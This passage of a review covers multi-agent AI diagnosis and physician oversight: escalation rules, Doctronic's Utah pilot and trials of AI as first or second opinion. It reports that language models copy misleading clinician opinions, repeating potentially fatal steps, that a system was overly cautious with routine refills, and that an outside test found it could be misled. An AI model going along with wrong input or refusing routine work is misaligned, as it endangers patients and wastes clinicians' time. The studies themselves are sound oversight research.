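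A simplified example shows why both tables matter. Suppose that, of patients with a certain kind of chest pain, 10% are having a heart attack and 90% have acid reflux. An agent reports reflux for 90% of the patients who have it, but also for 20% of those having a heart attack. When the agent reports reflux, the chance of a heart attack is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%

If two more agents with the same error rates also report reflux, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a heart attack falls from 2.4% to 0.12%. If all three always make the same mistakes, it stays at 2.4%. Suppose that missing a heart attack is 200 times as harmful as an unnecessary review by a physician. Escalation is then worthwhile when the chance of a heart attack is above 0.5%, so a unanimous vote for reflux should go to a physician if the agents make the same mistakes, but not if their mistakes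 are independent.

The controller looks for the most harmful diagnosis that the agents could plausibly have missed. It lets the discussion continue while the risk is falling, and it can challenge the agents to rule out that diagnosis. It accepts an answer only when the expected harm and the remaining disagreement are low, and passes the case to the physician if a high-risk discussion stops making progress. In tests on simulated diagnoses and clinical datasets, it reduced high-risk misses and harmful consensus. A hospital would still have to decide how much worse one mistake is than another, and it may have too few confirmed cases of a rare disease to know how often the agents miss it.

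Fixed rules are a simpler way to guard against dangerous misses. In Utah, the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. These rules apply however confident the system is, but they cover only the dangers that someone listed in advance.

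### Whether the physician can do better

Passing a case to the physician helps only if the physician is more likely than the system to get it right. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of diagnosing one patient correctly and the physician has a 65% chance, while for a second patient the chances are 80% and 95%. A rule based only on the system's uncertainty would escalate the first case, raising the chance of a correct diagnosis by five percentage points, although escalating the second would raise it by 15. Learning-to-defer methods therefore estimate how well both the expert and the system would handle each case.

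The physician's skill can matter as much as the warning score. Suppose that, in the 200 cases from the earlier calculation, the physician corrects 60% of the wrong answers and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones. If the first votes determine which cases are sent, 82 errors are released, 34 go uncorrected and the physician adds six, for a total of 122. If the final votes determine it, the total is 149. If the physician corrects only 30% of the wrong answers, the totals rise to 148 and 162, so using the first votes prevents about 14 errors instead of 27.

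A correction rate that low is possible because cases that are hard for AI agents may also be hard for physicians. Nguyen and colleagues and the two Wang teams did not measure this, since they tested their rules against answer keys. Wang and colleagues suggest sending the physician the opposing evidence and a record of the dissent with each case, but they have not tested whether clinicians find this useful.

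Physicians' time also limits how many cases a system can escalate. The Dutch cancer teams spent five and a half minutes on each new patient. At that rate, 200 cases would take about 18 hours. The conformal method's health results imply escalating more than 700 cases in 1,000, which would take more than 65 hours. A hospital may therefore have to set coverage according to the hours its physicians have available, even if the selective risk is then higher than it would like.

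### Doctronic and its handover to doctors

Doctronic, a US company, has a multi-agent system in everyday use. Patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which can refer them to a doctor by video. Sacra's *Doctronic Multi Agent Consensus Triage*, a company profile for investors, reports that the agents must reach consensus before the patient sees any result. The patient then receives up to four diagnoses with probabilities, and cases that need a prescription, a laboratory test or more judgement go to a doctor.

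The company's researchers are less specific. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) describe a system of more than 100 agents with separate clinical roles that pass information to each other. They describe no rule for consensus, so it is unclear what counts as agreement or what happens to early dissent. If the doctor sees only the consensus, that dissent, the most useful warning sign, may already be lost.

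Money may also influence which patients see a doctor. The chats are free, and according to Sacra, the company earns its revenue when a case needs medication, laboratory work or a specialist. A high handover rate could therefore reflect medical caution, commercial interest or both.

Hayat and colleagues compared Doctronic with clinicians on 500 urgent-care visits. Doctronic's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and at least one of its top four matched in 95.4%. But the clinicians had received Doctronic's notes before seeing the patient, which may have anchored them to its diagnosis. The study did not follow the patients to find out whose diagnosis was right. All its authors own shares in the company behind Doctronic. Every patient saw a clinician, so the results do not show whether Doctronic can identify which patients need one.

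In one of these visits, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. Doctronic listed a viral throat infection first and strep throat third. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, noted swollen lymph nodes and redness in the throat, and treated the patient for strep. A reviewing physician judged neither note better than the other. More discussion among the agents could not have revealed the daughter's illness, because it was not in Doctronic's notes.

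Independent evidence comes mainly from a Utah pilot in which Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, a simpler task than diagnosis. The chatbot checks the patient's history and prescription and passes anything that needs more attention to a doctor. In the first phase, a physician also reviews every refill, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Zach Boyd, head of the state's AI office, said the system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to halt the programme, citing the risk of side effects and drug interactions.

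News From The States reported that Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but an outside test had found potential weaknesses when users try to mislead the system. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that by October 2026, reviewing physicians had agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommendations at first and 97% after a second review. The state plans to reduce human oversight gradually if the pilot meets its safety thresholds.

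Neither figure would meet Utah's standard for Legion, although the two companies' agreements and medicines differ. Physicians must review Legion's first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%. These reviews may still miss rare harms. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 250 requests on average, there is a 37% chance that the first 250 will contain none.

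## How physicians settle disagreements with AI opinions

A panel's report may contradict the physician's view or contain a disagreement among the agents. Most evidence on how physicians handle these disagreements comes from studies with a single AI opinion, where only the physician and the AI can disagree. Two studies from 2026 let clinicians examine disagreements between agents, but neither measured whether the clinicians reached the right conclusion.

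### What the physician sees and does

The physician can write down a diagnosis before reading the AI's opinion or read that opinion first. Software can then set the two side by side. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a system that does this with a table. It lists every candidate diagnosis, shows whether the physician, the AI or both proposed it, and comments briefly on the evidence for and against. If the physician of the boy with the breast lump had thought only of gynaecomastia, a table for his case might look like this:

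| Diagnosis | Proposed by | For | Against or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gynaecomastia | Physician and panel | Smooth mass, no calcifications | No hormone results, testes still prepubertal |
| Fibroadenoma | Panel | Smooth oval mass | No tissue sample |
| Secretory carcinoma | Panel | Growth over six months, can look harmless on a scan | Rare, little blood flow |

The table shows a cancer the physician had not considered. But it omits the disagreement about the biopsy, which was about the next step rather than the diagnosis. Next steps therefore need their own rows, including the reason for any dissent. In this case, the reason given in one draft was that the examination and the scan were enough.

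Some disagreements end when someone supplies a missing fact. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for psychiatric follow-up that sorts missing facts by where the answer might be. If the patient's earlier data might contain it, an agent searches them. Otherwise, the clinician receives a question to ask at the next visit. For example, the data may show that a patient has become less active but not why. Neither method would supply the boy's hormone levels, because someone would have to order a blood test.

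Finally, the physician records a decision. In a test of *AD-CARE* (2026), a single agent that assesses patients for Alzheimer's disease, neurologists and radiologists could accept, modify or reject the agent's label. These options record what they did with the advice but not why. A more useful record would include the physician's first opinion, the evidence considered, whether it changed that opinion, and any pending tests. Without the first opinion, nobody can tell later whether the physician already agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

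### A trial with 70 clinicians

Everett and colleagues enrolled 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 39 were still training in their specialty (residents) and 31 were fully trained. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

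The AI was a single model, GPT-4, with custom instructions. The researchers randomly assigned small groups of participants to one of two orders:

- **AI as first opinion** (27 clinicians, 108 cases). The clinician pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before answering. The comparison table was optional.
- **AI as second opinion** (43 clinicians, 146 cases). The clinician answered first, using conventional resources such as Google or medical reference sites. The clinician then pasted the case and these answers into the system, read the AI's analysis and the table, and kept or revised each answer.

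In both groups, clinicians could then discuss the case with the AI. The average score was 85% with the AI as first opinion, 82% with the AI as second opinion and 75% with conventional resources only.

However, no separate group worked without AI. The 75% is the second-opinion group's score before they saw the AI's analysis, so the rise to 82% compares the same clinicians on the same cases. Part of that rise could come from looking at a case again, and measuring that part would take a group that reviewed its answers without AI. A second look cannot explain the first-opinion group's 85%, because that group answered only once, but comparing the 85% with the 75% means comparing different clinicians.

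The paper gives two scores for the AI alone, 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The first is probably a median and the second a mean, since the median in the discussion section is 89.5%. Both scores are based on only 30 AI answers, and neither differs clearly from the scores of clinicians who used the AI.

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The plausible range ran from 1.7 points in favour of the second-opinion order to 7.6 points in favour of the first-opinion order. The first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone ("clinically actionable decisions" in the paper). This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary comparisons.

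In the second-opinion group, scores on a four-point scale for actionable decisions rose with the AI's advice in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 lower scores fell by one point and the other by two, while 13 of the improved scores rose by three or four. Altogether, the clinicians gained 102 points and lost 13. The scale measures the quality of the answers, so it cannot show whether any of the 12 worse decisions would have harmed a patient.

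In the second-opinion group, 14 of the 43 clinicians sent the AI only the case and their answers, with no further discussion, yet all 14 changed at least one answer after reading its analysis. The system failed to show the comparison table in 10% of that group's cases.

One clinician in the first-opinion group noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. When the clinician objected, the AI immediately agreed and corrected itself. The correction was right, but a model that agrees this readily may also agree with a clinician who is wrong.

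### When the AI anchors on the physician

Clinicians and AI can each anchor on the other's opinion. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's analysis had more influence on clinicians who read it first, and they cite earlier radiology studies that found such an effect. They did not measure this in their own trial, but they did measure the opposite effect, in which the AI stays too close to what the clinician has written.

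The researchers instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In the second-opinion group, however, the AI received the case and the answers together, so it already had the answers when it began its analysis. To see whether this mattered, the researchers took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's diagnoses with those that second-opinion clinicians had recorded before seeing the AI's.

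When the AI was given the clinician's three diagnoses first, its own list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it was not. Complete overlap on next steps rose from 24% to 52%. The sample covered only two of the six patients, but the gap in diagnoses is large, at 14 cases to one.

If the AI copies a diagnosis from the physician, the comparison table misleadingly lists it as proposed by both, and the physician may take this for independent support. The software could avoid this by first sending the AI only the case and saving its answer before showing the AI the physician's opinion.

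Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's opinion affected 21 versions of eight models, some of which differed only in how much they reasoned before answering. No clinician took part in the conversations. They gave the models 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first alone and then with a clinician's opinion prepared in advance. The expert version of this opinion included the correct diagnosis, and the misleading version left it out.

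With the expert opinion, all 21 models listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading opinion, the models listed it less often by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of them. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting was practically unaffected. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points on its higher reasoning settings.

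The loss matters more to a physician than the gain, even though the gain looks much larger. A physician who gives the AI the correct diagnosis already has it, so the AI adds little by repeating it. When a misleading opinion makes the AI drop the correct diagnosis, neither the AI nor the physician has it, and this is when the physician most needed a second opinion.

The misleading opinions also included next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the average repetition rate from 32.1% to 5.3%.

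A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested such prompts on three models and found that they recovered the accuracy lost to misleading opinions while keeping the benefit of expert ones. Physicians who share an opinion with an AI should therefore also share any doubts they have about it.

Some models also changed their answers readily when a clinician argued with them, while others hardly changed theirs. Misleading arguments could change the answers of even otherwise resistant models. A physician therefore cannot treat a changed answer as proof that the objection was correct.

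### Diagnosing before or alongside the AI

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* found that physicians who read an AI's opinion first agreed with it less often than those who did not, the opposite of what would be expected if reading it first anchored them. The study's agent, PULSE, proposes diagnoses several times, searches the medical literature for the most frequent ones and then gives a final answer. The study used 82 difficult case reports in endocrinology, the specialty that deals with hormones.

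The five junior specialists described earlier answered alone before seeing PULSE's suggestions. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output alongside the case from the start. Accuracy was similar under both arrangements, with the leading diagnosis right in 48% to 56% of cases for the physicians who answered first and in 45% to 62% for those who used PULSE throughout.

The two groups' mistakes differed, however. PULSE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. The published percentages imply that each physician who answered first ended up right in at most three of those 35, while physicians who used PULSE throughout were right in three to 14. But each physician who used PULSE throughout was also wrong in six to 20 of the cases PULSE had right, compared with four to ten for those who answered first.

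Physicians who had finished their own diagnosis thus moved closer to PULSE than those who worked with it from the start. Perhaps they treated its answer as a verdict on their own, while the others used it as one more source of ideas. But the groups had different members, and only one included residents, so the timing may not explain the difference. A cleaner test would change only when the AI's diagnoses appear, as one of the comparison systems in *DiagLink* (2026) does for 12 physicians with simulated patients.

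Neither this study nor the trial by Everett and colleagues shows that one order makes physicians more accurate overall than the other. The main reason to have the physician answer first is that it leaves a record of what they thought without the AI. This seems to add little work. In the trial, cases took an average of 11.5 minutes when the physician answered first and 10.5 minutes when the AI did.

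In the endocrinology study, PULSE identified rare conditions that residents left off their lists, such as Liddle syndrome, an inherited cause of high blood pressure. But it was weaker at rejecting dramatic explanations. For example, it could attribute high blood calcium to cancer when the cause was prolonged immobility. When an AI proposes a rare disease, a physician can ask which finding in this patient makes it more likely than the ordinary explanation.

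### Simulated clinicians and real overseers

Some systems designed to include a physician have not yet been tested with one. HetMedAgent, described in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, uses separate models for electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound to predict whether a heart patient will need admission to hospital, why, and how severe the illness will be. If a prediction is too uncertain, the system passes the case to a "clinician agent", which is a human in this design.

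The uncertainty score is the average of three numbers: how unsure the most confident specialist model is, how much the specialists' findings differ, and how poorly the steps of the reasoning fit together. With two specialists, the second number is

conflict = (1 − s) / 2

where s measures how similar the two findings are in meaning, from −1 to 1. This can overstate conflict, since an electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity and an ultrasound shows its structure and movement. The two findings can differ without contradicting each other.

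In the experiment, 114 of 613 cases (18.6%) had a score above 0.5 and would have gone to a clinician. The system's predictions were less accurate in these cases than in the rest, so the score identified harder cases. No clinician reviewed them, however, and the researchers used the known outcomes to simulate a clinician's feedback.

That feedback also adjusts the threshold, which rises by 0.001 when the clinician accepts the system's answer and falls by 0.001 when the clinician changes it. The threshold therefore tends to rise as long as clinicians accept more than half of the answers. Even if 40% of those answers needed correcting, the system would gradually send clinicians fewer cases. Clinicians who accepted wrong answers would speed this up, a risk that a simulation based on correct answers cannot reveal.

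*MedSyn* (Sayin, Schlicht and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversation of several steps instead of a single handover. The physician knows only the patient's main complaint, while an AI assistant has the full clinical note. The physician questions the assistant until confident enough to write the diagnosis. In the published test on 1,000 hospital records, language models played both parts, and real physicians only reviewed the resulting diagnoses and conversations.

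When Gemma2 played the physician, 26% of the disease categories it named were correct when it knew only the complaint, 34% when it read the full note without any conversation, and 38% after the conversation. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the additional facts. The physicians who reviewed the conversations found them promising but noticed that the model sometimes gave an old condition as the main diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1, in the same role, rarely asked the assistant anything, although its instructions required it to.

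Real physicians made the decisions in Google's study of guardrailed AMIE, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). The AI interviews an actor playing a patient but may not give individual medical advice. A primary care physician later reviews the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit and authorises the diagnosis and plan. Physicians review every case, including those where the AI is confident but wrong.

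However, the physician still depends on what the AI asked. In the Doctronic visit described earlier, the clinician learned about the daughter's strep infection by seeing the patient. A physician reviewing a finished interview would learn this only if the AI had asked about illness in the family or someone contacted the patient again. The study also focused on the quality of the approved consultations, which is the result that matters to patients but combines the AI's work with the physician's corrections.

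### When clinicians judge between several agents

Koh and colleagues compared reports from several agents with a report from a single agent. Their system uses activity, sleep and phone data and short questionnaires to predict how a person's mental health will develop over the next two weeks, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. Four agents examine the same data separately, one each for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. Another agent combines their assessments, and the four can object if the combined version misrepresents their own. The clinician can still see the original assessments and any objections.

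Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians each read two reports from this system and two from a single agent given the same summary of the data, then rated both kinds of report on a seven-point scale.

| How well the report helped clinicians | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Find alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 |
| Find grounds to challenge the assessment | 4.45 | 5.07 |
| Tell what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 |
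| Decide which concerns come first | 4.95 | 5.02 |
| Through the amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 |

Only the first three differences were statistically significant. Clinicians could tell from the disagreements what to check but not what to do first, which also depended on treatment and recent events in the patient's life. Few wanted to read the whole discussion during a visit. One asked to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved". Another found the suggested follow-up questions "fairly generic" and would have reworded them for each patient.

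The ratings measure what clinicians found helpful, not whether they judged the cases correctly. The multi-agent report also came with extra screens showing the objections and evidence, so its advantage may come from those screens rather than the additional agents.

A separate test without clinicians shows why the original assessments are worth keeping. Of 295 cases in which someone's condition worsened, the complete system predicted 118, while a version that skipped the combining step predicted 137. Combining the assessments lowered the false-alarm rate from 20.7% to 14.4%, or by about 130 false alarms, but a clinician who saw only the combined report would have received 19 fewer correct warnings.

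In MDTRoom, by Kuai and colleagues, cards mark disagreements between agents. From a card, clinicians can find the disputed test result, compare how the agents interpreted it or ask them to reconsider. The 12 participants rated the ease of seeing why agents disagreed at 5.58 out of 7 with MDTRoom, compared with 3.25 with the plain transcript.

MDTRoom also changed the order in which participants read. Nine of the 12 said they started with the patient's data, especially the disputed items, and then turned to the agents' reasoning. With the transcript, they had read the reasoning first and then struggled to trace it back to the data. Starting with the data lets clinicians interpret a finding before they read an agent's interpretation.

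However, asking agents to reconsider carries a risk. One participant gave the agents her own interpretation of a disputed finding. Their later reasoning became stronger, and she became more confident. If the agents were repeating her view, as the models in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues often did, she had no new evidence for her added confidence.

### A two-to-one split

An invented case shows how a physician might examine a dissent. A 64-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. A blood test shows raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Three agents give separate initial opinions. Two rank a heart attack first. The third ranks aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) first and cites a nurse's note that the man's blood pressure was 168/94 in the right arm and 128/80 in the left.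 The choice is urgent because blood thinners given for a heart attack can make bleeding from a tear worse.

A weaker dissent might arise in a patient whose blood pressure is the same in both arms. The third agent again names dissection, this time because dissection can cause chest pain and because, it claims, the X-ray shows a widened aorta. The X-ray report describes a normal aorta. The votes are the same in both cases, but four questions distinguish the two dissents.

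| Question | Sound dissent | Weak dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the key finding in the record? | Yes, the nurse measured both arms | No, the X-ray report contradicts it |
| Does it favour this diagnosis over the majority's? | Yes, a heart attack would not usually cause such a difference | Chest pain fits both |
| Has the majority explained it? | No, neither agent mentions the left arm | There is no real finding to explain |
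| Does the agent give the same reason when asked again separately? | Yes, it quotes the same note | No, it gives a different reason |

The first three questions resemble rules Lu and colleagues wrote for agents in their experiments. Agents reconsidering their votes had to change them if others supplied direct evidence they had missed, but not because of weak or invented reasoning. An agent assigned to challenge diagnoses could reject one only with a specific counterargument from the patient's record. The fourth question is the least decisive because an agent can make the same mistake consistently.

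The majority opinion needs the same scrutiny. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to count a later agent's agreement as a second opinion only if that agent has gone back to the source material and added something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. If the two agents that diagnosed a heart attack are copies of one model and both overlooked the nurse's note, their votes amount to little more than one opinion.

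A sound dissent does not have to be the most likely diagnosis to change what the physician does. Suppose that 5% of patients like this man have a dissection, and that such a difference between the arms occurs in 30% of patients with a dissection and 5% of those without. The chance of a dissection is then

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 24%

The majority may well be right about the heart attack, but a 24% chance of a torn aorta is too high to ignore. The physician can first repeat the blood pressure measurement in both arms, which takes a few minutes. If the pressures now match and the first reading was a mistake, the chance of a tear falls to about 4%. If the difference remains, the physician can order a CT scan of the aorta to look for a tear directly. Further discussion among the agents would only delay the scan.

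If the physician consults the agents again, they should ask about a finding ("Does the difference between the arms change your ranking?") rather than offer a diagnosis the agents may copy ("I think this is a dissection"). The physician should record their own view before the agents reply.

The entry might read: "Heart attack more likely, dissection not ruled out. Pressure difference confirmed on repeat measurement. Blood thinners withheld until CT." If the scan shows no tear, the hospital should not count the dissent as an error when it reviews the panel's performance. At a 24% chance of dissection, about three out of four such scans would show no tear, and the dissenting agent was the only one to use the nurse's measurement.

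## How wrong or divided advice affects clinicians' trust

A physician who examined every dissent as closely as the one about the man with chest pain would have little time for patients, so physicians have to decide how carefully to check each piece of advice. That depends partly on how much they trust its source. Most of the experiments on wrong advice gave clinicians a single AI opinion. Most experiments with several AI opinions tested lay people on non-medical subjects.

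### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, which *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the willingness to rely on others under uncertainty. Reliance is behaviour, namely how often someone follows the advice. Calibration is how well reliance matches the quality of the advice, so a well-calibrated physician follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

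Trust can rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose a physician starts using an AI adviser in January and has grown used to it by December. Each month the physician sees 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's stated trust, out of 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Advice handled correctly | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

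Between January and December, the physician's trust in the AI rose, and so did the number of cases in which they followed its advice, from 72 to 88. They handled the same number of cases correctly, so a study that counted only those would find no change. But in January the physician followed 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, while by December the two rates were nearly the same, at 90% and 80%. If the AI were right in 95 of 100 cases, the physician would handle more cases correctly with the December habits than with the January ones, about 87 against 79. A score can therefore rise because the physician follows a good adviser more often, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

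In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI answers by how much they would rely on them, and only a first-place ranking counted as trust. They trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers from an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 and distrusted 4.6% of its right ones. For a non-agentic version, the figures were 27.4% and 52.9%. The distrust figures may overstate distrust, because a physician who ranked a right answer second, behind another right answer, would count as distrusting it. Ranking an answer first also doesn't show that the physician would have acted on it.

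Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measuring trust, reliance and acceptance often does not show when AI is useful to clinicians. This matters for panels because the studies of MDTRoom and the psychiatric reports described earlier relied mainly on clinicians' ratings.

### When a single adviser is wrong

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of how physicians respond to errors in an AI's advice. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources as they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations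 contained deliberate errors.

In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of the cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, that the physicians had never received. They could have caught the error without any outside knowledge by checking the case for that test.

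Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. A reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, so these scores are not exactly the percentages of correct diagnoses.

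These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from the other three, where the misled group would have scored about 62%. Many physicians may not have read the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no group without access to the AI, so part of the difference may come from help the second group missed rather than harm the errors caused. Everyone also took the course, so the trial can't show whether training protects physicians at all, only that it didn't protect them fully.

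An earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI was an image model, not a language model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations marked the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

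Clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 points with a reasonably accurate model and by 4.4 points when the model also gave explanations, according to OR Manager (2023). With a biased model, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, accuracy fell 11.3 points below the unaided level. Explanations did little to prevent these errors, even when they highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but the clinician still has to work out how it did so and why the result is wrong.

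Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they too incorrectly rated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

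Recording their own judgement first may not be enough to protect physicians from unreliable advice either. Bihorac describes a study in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's were no more accurate overall. A first opinion is still worth keeping as a record, but a physician cannot tell from it that the AI has become less reliable.

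People also reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten sets of human and AI judgements, in which the two disagreed about a third of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, but people adopted its answer in only 34% of those cases, so they rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases. Any remedy that only makes physicians more suspicious would lead them to reject more correct advice.

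### How capable physicians think the models are

Physicians who read a model's written work may judge its ability differently than its test scores would suggest. Xu and colleagues prepared nine cases from different specialties and collected analyses of them from language models and physicians with different levels of expertise. Each analysis covered the questions to ask the patient, the diagnosis and the principles of treatment. Eleven physicians helped develop the criteria, and 37 then scored and ranked the analyses.

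Xu and colleagues used these ratings to calculate a "perceived capability" score for each model, which they compared with the model's results on medical benchmarks. Perceived capability rose with benchmark performance, but the same benchmark gain raised it less when the model was already good.

One explanation is that the two scores measure different things. Most benchmarks check a final answer. According to Xu and colleagues, physicians care less about absolute correctness than about clinical validity, which includes whether the reasoning fits real clinical work and limits the risk to the patient. A model can improve at exam questions without getting better at deciding what to ask a patient. Another possibility is that physicians cannot tell two strong models apart by reading their analyses. In that case they would trust the weaker one too much or the stronger one too little. The study measured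 physicians' opinions of written analyses, not whether they would have followed them, so it cannot show how much harm this misplaced trust does.

Clinicians' habit of judging advice by the quality of its reasoning may also favor a panel's report. In the experiment by Bokov and colleagues, the final reports were clearly more coherent than the main role's first opinion, but the differential diagnosis hardly improved. A physician's trust in such a report could therefore increase more than its accuracy.

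### What a second or third AI opinion changes

Physicians may be more likely to check the evidence when they can see that AI agents disagree, and they may find a unanimous panel harder to doubt than a single model. Experiments with lay people give some support to both ideas, though the detailed results complicate the use of dissent as a safeguard.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 online workers to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the same AI's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answer. People with this second opinion followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

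The reason lies in the cases where the two advisers disagreed. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical person with no second opinion followed the AI about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When a second person, who agreed with the AI on about half of the reviews, contradicted it, these rates fell to about 72% and 59%. The rate fell further when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

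A second experiment, with 516 people, presented some of the second opinions as coming from another AI. The stated source made no clear difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were less accurate than those who had only the first AI's answer.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested a setup closer to a real panel, giving 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants used short profiles to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for people on their own.

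The table shows what participants did when their first answer differed from that of the majority in a panel of three.

| Prediction | Panel's vote | Switched when the majority was right | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 75% |
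| Second date | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Second date | Two to one | 37% | 65% |

When participants initially disagreed with most of the AI panel, a single dissenting AI made them much more likely to keep their answer, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. Participants ended up right 53% to 57% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 47% to 51% of the time when it was split. Their confidence rose after a unanimous vote and fell after a split one.

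Compared with a single AI, panels of three AIs raised accuracy in two of the three tasks (from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, for example), but panels of five did not significantly raise it in any. After a three-to-two vote, participants were no more accurate than they had been before seeing the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and the effort of reconciling so many opinions. In a follow-up with 88 more people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

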